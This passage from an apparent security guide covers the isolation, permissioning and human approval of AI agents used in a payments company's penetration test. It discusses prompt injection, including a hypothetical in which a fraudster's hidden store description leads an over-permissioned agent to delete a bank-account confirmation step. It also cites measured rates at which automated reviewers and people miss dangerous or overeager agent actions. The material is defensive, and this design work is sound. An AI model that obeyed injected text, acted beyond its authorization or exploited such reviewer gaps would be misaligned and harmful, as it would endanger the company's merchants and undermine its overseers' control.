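| Download a package directly from a public registry | No connection |
| Search the virtual machine and staging servers for passwords and keys | Only credentials made for this test, none of which work elsewhere |
| Request credentials from the cloud host's metadata service | No response |
| Ask the model to open a page on the outside server with the provider's web tools | The tools are unavailable, and the outside server records no visit |

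The engineer should repeat the attempts to connect to the outside from the mirror and from each staging server, as if the agent had already taken them over. This check matters most for the kind of failure OpenAI had. Its sandbox would probably have passed a simple connection test, since the outbound controls blocked the agent's direct attempt, but the same test from Artifactory would have reached the internet. Irregular's machines would have failed on the first outside connection.

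The results can also depend on when the checks run and under which account. Harbor's *Network Policy*, the documentation for a tool that runs agent tests, notes that one of its network settings applies while the agent is working but not during setup. A check run in the wrong phase could therefore make the network seem more or less restricted than it is for the working agent. The engineer should start the sandbox exactly as the testers will and run the checks under the agent's own account.

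If any result differs from the table, the team should fix the cause and rerun the whole test, because a repair in one place can open a route in another. A script can repeat most of the checks whenever a new virtual machine starts and keep the agent from running unless every result matches. A pass shows only that these routes were closed during the test, and it can't rule out an unknown flaw in the mirror or the virtual machine software.

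### When a test has to run on production

Some questions can't be answered by testing a copy. The live payment application may have different settings from the staging copy, and it uses the real fraud-checking service instead of a stand-in. The team should still do everything it can in staging first, then use the live application to answer a specific question, such as whether a login bypass that worked in staging also works there.

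The safest approach is to keep the agent in its sandbox, where it can write the check and explain the likely effects, and have a tester run it by hand. The agent never connects to production, so it can't try something else there when the first attempt fails. This works for one or two checks but becomes too slow when each result determines the next step.

If the agent does need a connection, the sandbox should allow connections only to one address and one port on the live application. METR's guidance for such engagements similarly recommends naming exactly what the agent may reach and blocking everything else. The January authorization excludes the live application, so the chief technology officer would have to sign a new one with its own dates and limits. The team should use test accounts, choose a quiet hour and confirm that it can restore the system from a backup. An engineer who knows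 the application should be present and able to cut the connection immediately.

Even a sandbox that permits only one address can't stop some requests from reaching other companies, because the live application at that address forwards them, for example to the fraud-checking firm or a bank. Before anyone opens the connection, the payments engineers have to trace where each planned request will go, and the team has to drop any that would reach a company that hasn't given permission.

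## Limiting the agent's tools, credentials and permissions

The payments team's sandbox lets the agent reach three staging servers, and its permissions determine what it can do to them. An ordinary test account lets it log in as a merchant and look for flaws. If it had the database administrator's password, it could delete every record in the staging copy without finding a flaw.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. If an administrator forgets to grant a necessary permission, the program fails and someone notices, but an unnecessary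 permission can go unnoticed for years.

Least privilege is control AC-6 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. AC-6 allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access that their assigned tasks require. That wording covers an AI agent, although AC-6 does not mention AI. NIST also tells organizations to consider creating extra roles and accounts where needed to keep privileges low.

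### Why an agent is harder to limit than an ordinary program

An engineer can read a backup program's code and list the files it needs. The access an agent needs is harder to predict because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so developers often give it access to everything. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default have full access to all their tools and data and can call any tool at any time. In OpenAI's fake-accounts case, for example, GPT-6 Astra had an administrative database connection that the task should not have needed.

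Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, and so can leak the documents. The same leak could happen if the two permissions belonged to different agents that exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how permissions spread across several agents might combine.

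Agents also differ from ordinary programs in that they may follow instructions they find in what they read. A backup program, for example, copies a document without acting on its contents.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of doing what its user wants. The text can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection).

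*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a website inserts a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. Language models have no reliable equivalent, because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text.

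Security agents are especially exposed because attackers write much of what these agents read. A malware author can leave a message for an analyst's agent in the program's text strings. The owner of a phishing page can hide one in the page's code, and anyone who sends a request to a web server may be able to leave text in its log. For example, the log that Hugging Face's responders analyzed in July contained commands from the agents that had broken in.

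The agent can't avoid such material, because its job is to examine it. It also can't ignore every instruction the material contains, since some are genuine, such as a note on a login page explaining how to sign in. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on tasks that included helpful instructions of this kind. Filters meant to detect injections had so much trouble distinguishing helpful instructions from injected ones that agents completed almost no tasks.

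Estimates of how often injection succeeds vary widely. Muruaga cites a test in which 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks on four models succeeded far more often, averaging 90.55% when the agents decided what to do step by step and 79.05% when they made a plan first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complex instructions.

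Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but the payments team expects to start 1,000 runs, and each could read the same hostile text. The team should therefore plan for an agent that accepts an injected instruction and limit what that agent can do next.

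### Choosing identities and credentials

The agent should have its own account on every system it uses. If it shares a tester's account, the company can't tell their actions apart in the log or suspend the agent without locking out the tester. Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives permissions a "principal" and define it as the unit of accountability. NIST lists shared accounts among the types an organization may want to prohibit.

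A separate account also keeps the agent from inheriting the tester's rights. A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it, so an agent that a tester starts on an office laptop may be able to use saved passwords, the company's source code and an open session on the live application.

Muruaga gives a precise rule for passing on only part of a person's access. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the resources *R*, actions *A* and classes of data *D* that someone may use, and the pairs of actions *X* that they may not combine. An agent that works for a person gets the combination of the person's scope and the scope of its own role:

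*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The agent has only the permissions that appear in both the tester's scope and its role's scope, and it must follow every prohibition in either. If the tester may change source code but the scanning role may not, the scanning agent can't change it. The tester also can't give the agent a permission that the tester lacks.

Credentials for the target systems should last only as long as the task. If checking one flaw takes about two hours, a login that expires after four leaves room for delays. Expiry matters because agents leave secrets where later runs can find them, as OpenAI's agents did with key material in a shared cache. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends that organizations revoke or narrow permissions in general when the task ends. A short expiry will sometimes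 interrupt useful work, so the tester needs a quick way to renew the login for the same task.

Ideally, the agent never has access to the credential. A credential broker, which is a program outside the sandbox, holds secrets for the agent. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the broker checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. OpenAI recommends this for third-party services because code that the agent writes can read any secret in its environment, even one that came from a secure store. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex has a simpler protection, which lets setup programs use secrets but removes those secrets before the agent starts.

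A broker lets the agent use an account without being able to copy its password. If the broker forwards every request, a manipulated agent can still delete records without seeing the password, so the broker has to check what each request does as well as where it goes. Some tests require the agent to handle secrets directly. For example, to test whether the staging application ends a login session properly, the agent has to see and alter the session cookie, a string that identifies a logged-in user. The team can run those tests on disposable accounts with invented data.

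### Limiting what each tool can do

An agent should start with read access and get write access only when a task requires it. In Codex's read-only mode, for example, the agent can read files and answer questions but needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. OpenAI (2026) limits its own staff's use of Codex with rules that distinguish between forms of the same command. One rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, but that permission doesn't cover merging them. Administrators can also impose settings that users can't override.

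Even read access needs limits. A command that changes nothing can still print a password if the agent's account is allowed to read it. Every additional file or page the agent reads may also contain a prompt injection. In a badly designed web application, even a scanner that only requests pages may change data.

Limits on tools should also cover their arguments, the values that the agent supplies when it calls a tool. The same email tool can send a report to a colleague or a customer database to a stranger, depending on its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with a simpler defense that removed tools the task did not appear to need but ignored arguments. It either blocked a tool entirely, which prevented legitimate work, or allowed every use of it, which let attacks through. The payments team's scanning tool should accept only the three staging addresses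 and the agreed types of scan.

Limits on arguments work poorly for a shell, because the argument is itself a command, and a harmless-looking command can run a script that does almost anything. An agent that tests exploits needs to run its own code, so the team has to rely more on restricting the account the agent runs under and the network around it.

Rate caps limit how much a mistaken agent can do before someone notices. At five requests a second, the payments agent could still send 162,000 requests in a nine-hour day, which is plenty for a scan, and a healthy web server should cope with that rate. Spending also needs a cap for the whole test, because a limit of $200 a run would allow $200,000 over 1,000 runs. Muruaga's system also caps how many irreversible actions agents can take and how far they can pass work down a chain of other agents.

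### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because an injection that changes the agent's goal may also cause it to ignore rules in its prompt. Progent and Muruaga's system both do this by checking each tool call before it takes effect.

Progent compares each tool call with a list of rules about tools and arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages, but only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task's requirements become clearer. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow anything that the old ones did not. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions but requires approval for any that add them, so an injection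 that manipulates the rule-writing model still can't add a permission by itself. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, also takes account of what the agent has already done. It sorts tools into types, such as reading, writing and sending data outside, and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited combination. Sorting keeps the rules manageable. The 32 tools in one set of office tasks form 496 possible pairs, but Muruaga's eight types for them form only 28.

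Both papers used AgentDojo, a test set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Shi and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent. They set Progent to approve every added permission automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. To simulate an attacker who already controlled the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack.

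| System and test | Attack success without the system | Attack success with it | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Agentic Principal Chain, AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% | Across all AgentDojo tasks, 13.9 percentage points lower, or 8.6 with simulated human approvals |
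| Agentic Principal Chain, AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | As above |
| Agentic Principal Chain, AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% | As above |

Task completion fell more in banking, the setting closest to the payments company's business, from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with simulated approvals. A small gap in the rules can also undo much of the protection. The Agentic Principal Chain blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, another set of test attacks, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one prohibited pair from the rules. Even with complete rules, 60.4% of another 510 attacks got through, because each needed only a single action that the agent was allowed to take.

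The designers of both systems ran these tests themselves, but other researchers have also tested Progent. Narisetty and colleagues used a small open-weight model on AgentDojo and found that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one template for it and caution that a stronger one might do better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, of five defenses that held against fixed attacks, only Progent also held against attacks that adapted to the defense.

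The evidence on usefulness is less encouraging. Li and colleagues found that agents using Progent completed far fewer legitimate tasks when they had more tools, because accurate rules became harder to write. Their tasks offer an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. All of their tasks also require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

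A penetration test depends on changing plans, so restrictions may hinder it to a degree closer to that seen in AgentDyn than in AgentDojo. Neither benchmark tests an agent whose legitimate job is to break into something. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes choosing the right rules as an unsolved problem, even where software can enforce them. Choosing them is easier for the payments team than for most because its test has three targets and a fixed list of techniques, so a person can write the rules by hand.

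### Permissions for the payments test

The payments team can divide the work among three agents, each with its own account. The January authorization covers finding and reporting flaws but not repairing them, so the payments engineers, who own the code, run the patching agent on a copy of the code. A public model is usually enough for patching, so they don't need reduced-refusal access. The figures below are invented, and a team would adjust them after a trial run.

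| | Scanning | Exploit validation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Map the staging application and list suspected flaws | Find out whether one suspected flaw is exploitable | Write a fix for one confirmed flaw |
| Operator and model | Red team, reduced refusals | Red team, reduced refusals | Payments engineers, public model |
| May read | Pages and service responses from the three targets | One suspected-flaw report and the target it names | One confirmed-flaw report and a copy of the affected code |
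| May change | Its own results | The named target, using techniques that the authorization permits | The copy of the code |
| Credentials | One merchant test account, through a broker | Only the test accounts needed for that flaw, for up to four hours | None for company systems |
| Tools | Scanner and web requests with fixed destinations | Shell in a disposable virtual machine; web requests to the named target | Code editor and automated tests, with no route to the staging servers |
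| Caps | Five requests a second; $50 a run | One request a second; $200 a run | Two hours; $50 a run |
| Output | List of suspected flaws in a fixed format | Exploit and evidence | Proposed code change, which the agent can't merge or install |

The controls outside the agents should block anything the table doesn't list. For exploit validation, the team has to enforce the request limit and destination at the network, because the agent could write a script that ignores the web tool's settings. A total budget of, say, $20,000 would stop many small runs from adding up to a large bill.

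The platform engineer should set these permissions, and someone else should control the logs. This follows NIST's separation of duties control (AC-5), under which the people who administer access should not also administer audits. The agents and testers should not be able to change the permissions or the logs.

Separate agents help only if hostile text can't pass freely between them. A scanning agent that has read an injection could copy it into its list of suspected flaws, where the next agent would read it. The fixed format reduces this risk by accepting only a target address, a page and a flaw type from a prepared list. The tester writes any further explanation. The engineers should likewise write their own description of the confirmed flaw for the patching agent rather than paste in the exploit agent's notes.

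A real attacker might combine two flaws that look minor separately, and dividing the work this way would miss that attack because each exploit agent is limited to one flaw. When a tester suspects that two flaws can be combined, the team can issue a task that covers both, with the accounts and targets that the test needs.

The table also can't limit the access an agent gains when an exploit succeeds. If an exploit gives the validation agent administrator rights on a staging server, as intended, the agent could read or delete anything there, whatever rights it started with. The remaining protection comes from the isolated network, the invented data and credentials that work nowhere else.

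### One injected instruction under two sets of permissions

Suppose the engineers replaced the customer records when they built the staging copy but missed one merchant's store description. A fraudster wrote the description on the live application months ago, hoping one of the company's AI tools would read it. In it, the fraudster tells any such tool that the confirmation step for changing a merchant's bank account is faulty, and that the company wants the tool to remove the step from the source code.

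Suppose the team has given one agent all three jobs. The agent runs under a tester's own account, and the network lets it reach the company's code repository to write patches. The tester's account can merge urgent changes without review.

The agent reads the description while mapping the site and treats it as an instruction from the company. It opens the repository, deletes the confirmation step and merges the change under the tester's name. That night, an automatic process installs the new code on the live application. With the confirmation step gone, the fraudster can take over a merchant's account and redirect its payments. The investigators' first evidence is a log that attributes the change to the tester.

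With the permissions in the table, the scanning agent reads the same description and may accept it just as readily. But it has no repository account, no tool for changing code and no network route to the repository. If it tries to connect anyway, the firewall blocks and records the attempt. The agent can still falsely report a flaw in the confirmation step, and if an exploit agent and a tester both miss the mistake, the patching agent might write a change that removes the step. That change would exist only in a copy of the code until an engineer accepted it.

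The injected text could also lead the scanning agent to leave a real flaw off its list by labeling the flaw a known false alarm, and no permission in the table prevents this.

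## Human approval of actions while the tool is running

The payments team's permissions let the validation agent run exploits against a staging server, but the team can't tell from those permissions whether a particular exploit will read one invented record or crash the database. For such actions, the team can require human approval, which means a person allows or blocks an action before the agent carries it out. Nobody can review everything an agent does, so the team must first decide which actions need approval.

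### Sorting actions by risk

Four questions help to sort them:

- Can the team undo the action? A snapshot can restore a deleted staging record, but nobody can recall data that has left the company.
- How far does the effect reach? A locked test account inconveniences one tester, whereas a crashed database stops everyone's work.
- Could it disrupt a live service or expose a real person's data?
- How clearly does the written authorization allow it?

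An action's most serious risk should determine whether it needs human approval. For example, reading a file changes nothing, but an agent that reads real customers' details exposes them to the model's provider.

The last question is the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the closest matching name. In both cases the user's goal was clear but the target was not. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task.

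For the January test, the sorting might look like this:

| Agent's action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read pages or scan a listed target within the rate cap | Runs without approval | Leaves no lasting change |
| Try a login bypass with a supplied test account | Runs without approval | Affects one disposable account |
| Run a new exploit on a staging server | One tester approves | The team can restore the server, but the exploit may do more than expected |
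| Use a credential the agent found | Red team lead approves in writing | The credential may give wider access than it seems to |
| Run a check on the live application, under a separate authorization | Red team lead and application owner both approve | It could interrupt payments or expose real customers |
| Contact a system outside the target list | Software blocks it | Only the chief technology officer may add a target |

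### What the approver needs to see

An approver needs to know the exact action, its target, the reason for it and its expected effect. Many tools show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 cases, and the approval request gave the user too little information in 31. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

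The same command can also have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network access and records what the command changes, what sensitive files it reads and what it tries to contact. A separate model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

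With Caper, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. On 102 tasks that hid the damage inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The approver in these tests was a model, so the results don't show how much a record of effects would help a person, but a person who reads only the command lacks the same information.

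The payments team could borrow the idea by trying each new exploit on a spare copy of the staging server, provided the copy has no route to anything else. The tester would then see a request like this invented one:

- **Action:** Run exploit 14 once, using the version saved at 10:12.
- **Target:** Application server 192.0.2.21, which is on the target list.
- **Agent's reason:** To confirm that one merchant can read another merchant's records.
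- **Effect on the spare copy:** The exploit read two invented records and added a log entry. The server kept running.
- **Recovery:** Restore this morning's snapshot, which takes about ten minutes.
- **Authorization:** Exploits are permitted on this target until 18:00.

Software outside the agent should fill in every part of the approval request except the agent's reason, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could describe a harmful action as harmless. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of unauthorized actions when it saw those messages along with the results of tool calls. A human approver may still need the agent's reason to understand the request, but should treat it as a claim to check.

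### Four approval designs

Requiring a person to approve every action lets them stop any action but interrupts them constantly. Approval by exception uses rules to allow routine actions and forbid others, and sends only the rest to a person. A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. With automated review, a model evaluates the agent's requests and escalates some to a person.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three of these designs in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. The 44 who had an automated reviewer blocked 53.9%, and the 35 who wrote their own rules blocked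 39.6% (97 of 245).

The rules did poorly mainly because participants put off most decisions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The automated reviewer escalated all seven excess actions to every participant, but participants approved 46% of them. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between the rules and the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

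People seem to have judged requests partly by how helpful they sounded. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport, which nobody had asked it to do. The payments team's agent might offer to check whether a flaw also exists in the live application. The result would be useful, but the check is outside the authorization. If the rules firmly prohibit such checks, a busy tester doesn't have to decide whether to allow one.

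Users may review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because of poor design rather than danger, but they were evidently reading them. Devin, a coding agent described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), asks users to approve its plan and later its finished code changes.

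A penetration test changes course too often to follow a detailed plan. The payments team could instead approve a short plan each morning that names the day's targets and techniques, and use approval by exception for new exploits and any credentials found during the test. An automated reviewer could handle routine requests, such as writing to another folder.

### How Codex decides when to stop

Codex combines a sandbox, an approval policy and an optional automated reviewer called Auto-review. They work together as follows:

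1. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can do on its own. In the usual mode, it can edit files and run commands in its working folder but has no network access.
2. An action that stays inside those limits runs without review.
3. If an action would cross them, the approval policy decides whether Codex may ask for an exception. Under the "on-request" policy, it pauses and asks. Under "never", it has to work within the limits.
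4. Codex sends the request to the user or, if Auto-review is on, to a separate reviewing agent. That agent sees the conversation, relevant tool results and the proposed action, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning.
5. The reviewer assesses the risk and whether the user authorized the action. It can approve low and medium risks if the policy allows them. High risks also need enough authorization from the user, and the policy rejects critical ones.
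6. After a rejection, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by another route. It interrupts the agent after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a user can override a rejection, but the override permits only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can reject it again.

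*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how automated review reduces interruptions to users. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review, so manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

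Full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that users choose it out of frustration with frequent requests, even though the sandbox then no longer blocks malicious code, data leaks or searches for credentials. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to switch to Auto-review, warning that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment. These models are less likely to refuse a harmful step, and full access removes the check that might have caught it.

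In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded in 19.03% of 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI has since replaced the version of Auto-review that was tested.

The payments team's agent already runs in a virtual machine, which would still protect the rest of the company if the team gave the agent full access. But nothing would stop the agent before it ran a damaging exploit on a staging server. OpenAI's documentation does allow full access inside a container that provides its own isolation, when Codex's sandbox can't run there.

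Auto-review leaves part of this gap open because it checks only actions that go beyond the sandbox's limits. If the team adds the staging servers to the sandbox's approved addresses, exploits against them will run without review. The platform engineer therefore needs a separate checkpoint, such as a launcher outside the agent's control that holds each new exploit until a tester approves it. The launcher should be the only way for the agent's own code to reach a target.

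### How well people check requests

Anthropic's two accounts report that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests at one point and 97% later. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Researchers have to show people dangerous requests to find out whether they notice the danger.

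Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

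The participants worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose. The payments team's testers know their own systems and would probably do better. Anthropic also published the experiment to support making automated review the default. But a fall of about two-thirds during a session is hard to dismiss, and it fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, may also have contributed, since each request is a machine's proposal to act.

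Developers who carefully review an agent's code often still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for the developers' level of agent use. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and it can't show what causes these habits.

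Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to let through four types of risky action, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives developers something concrete to check, which is also a reason to show an exploit's observed effects.

Too many approval requests also lead people to turn them off. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run with Python. OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of its own staff. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic found that the share rises with experience.

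The payments team could check how carefully testers review requests by occasionally adding a fake one that they ought to reject, such as an exploit aimed at an unlisted address. The launcher would never run it, even if a tester approved it. If testers approve several of these, the team is sending them too many requests or showing them the wrong information.

### Errors by automated reviewers

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but their error rates depend heavily on the test. In the table, an overeager action is one an agent takes to help with a task without the user's authorization.

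| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7%, or 9.8% with deletion and data tampering included |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
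| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 128 ambiguous scenarios, tested independently | Missed 81% |

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

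The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately used tasks in which the target or the acceptable amount of damage was unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the 81% figure. Many of the misses came from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. The difference between 11% and 81% therefore reflects both harder decisions and unreviewed actions.

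These tests mostly concerned coding and system administration. In a penetration test, a reviewer could reject an authorized exploit because it looks dangerous, or approve an unauthorized one because it looks like part of the job. OpenAI lets organizations write their own review policy, so the payments team could include its target list and permitted techniques. The team should then test the policy on requests whose correct answers it already knows.

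In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked six of those it missed. Adding an inattentive person after the reviewer would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People can use their time better on a few requests that come with enough information to judge them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so a team that wants people to approve Claude Code's actions has to change the settings.

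### The payments team's approval load

If *N* agents each make *r* tool calls an hour, and a fraction *q* of those calls each need *t* minutes of human review, the approvers need *Nrqt* minutes of attention per hour. If the payments team runs ten agents at once and each makes 60 calls an hour, its approvers need 600*qt* minutes per hour.

| Design | Calculation | Attention needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
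| Check every call for ten seconds | 10 × 60 × 1 × 1/6 | 100 minutes |
| Stop 3% of calls for two minutes each | 10 × 60 × 0.03 × 2 | 36 minutes |

Checking all 600 calls an hour for ten seconds each would take more than one person's full attention, and ten seconds is hardly enough to examine an exploit. In Yan's study, people who reviewed all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. They still allowed two-fifths of the excess actions, even though the requests were in plain language and about everyday tasks. If the testers spent two minutes on every call, checking would take 20 people doing nothing else.

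Stopping 3% of calls is manageable, but agents will sometimes have to wait because some of the approver's 18 requests an hour will arrive together. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes to review, an agent waits about a minute and a half on average before the approver starts on its request. At 4%, the average wait is about four minutes. At 5%, reviews would fill the whole hour, so any delay would leave agents waiting.

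The approver would also reach 50 requests in less than three hours. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Changing approvers every two hours would limit each tester to about 36 requests in a row. A break may restore attention, though the experiment didn't test that.

An automated reviewer could take over the routine requests. At three escalations per 10,000 actions, the rate in OpenAI's illustration, ten agents would interrupt someone only once or twice in a nine-hour day. The payments team would probably be interrupted more often, because new exploits would still go to a tester.

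### Who may approve, and what silence means

An approver needs to understand the exploit and the limits of the authorization. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to name, before they start, the person who will run the first workflow and the person who will review it. For new exploits, the payments team could use a rota in which testers approve requests from colleagues' agents but not from their own, because the tester who started a run wants it to succeed and may already have accepted the agent's explanation. The agents' accounts should not be able to approve anything.

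Two people should approve an action when the team can't undo it or it could harm people outside the team. For a check on the live application, the red team lead can judge whether the exploit is within the authorization, and the application's owner can judge whether the service can withstand it. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer.

A second approver doesn't make up for careless checking. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If two people each miss that share and their mistakes are independent, about 75% of dangerous commands will get past both, so adding the second person raises the share stopped only from 14% to 25%. The increase is smaller if the second person trusts the first.

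The January authorization already treats silence as refusal, since the approver may simply be away. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't run an action if the automated review fails or times out. The payments team could let each request expire after 15 minutes. The agent would then continue with other permitted work and could resubmit the request once a tester was available. It should not keep asking, since repeated requests tire the approver, who may eventually approve one.

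An approval also needs an expiry time and should cover only the version of the exploit that the tester saw. If the agent edits the script or changes the target, it has to ask again. The launcher should also check that the exploit can finish within the authorized hours. If testing has to stop at 18:00, the launcher should refuse to start a 20-minute exploit that a tester approves at 17:55.

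## Human review of findings, exploits and patches

Once a tester at the payments company approves an exploit, the sandbox confines most of the damage it could do, but people then act on the results outside the sandbox. A developer could spend a week repairing a flaw that doesn't exist, or put off a dangerous one because the agent rated it minor. A bad patch could stop merchants from taking payments or leave the flaw open. Someone could use a working exploit left in a shared folder on the live application. An inaccurate report could also hide that the agent broke the terms of its authorization.

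In human review, a person checks a finished output before anyone relies on it or passes it on. OpenAI tells Daybreak customers to keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs, and Anthropic's managed-service customers may receive only reviewed work. At the payments company, the reviewer should be a different tester from the one who ran the agent.

### Reproducing a finding

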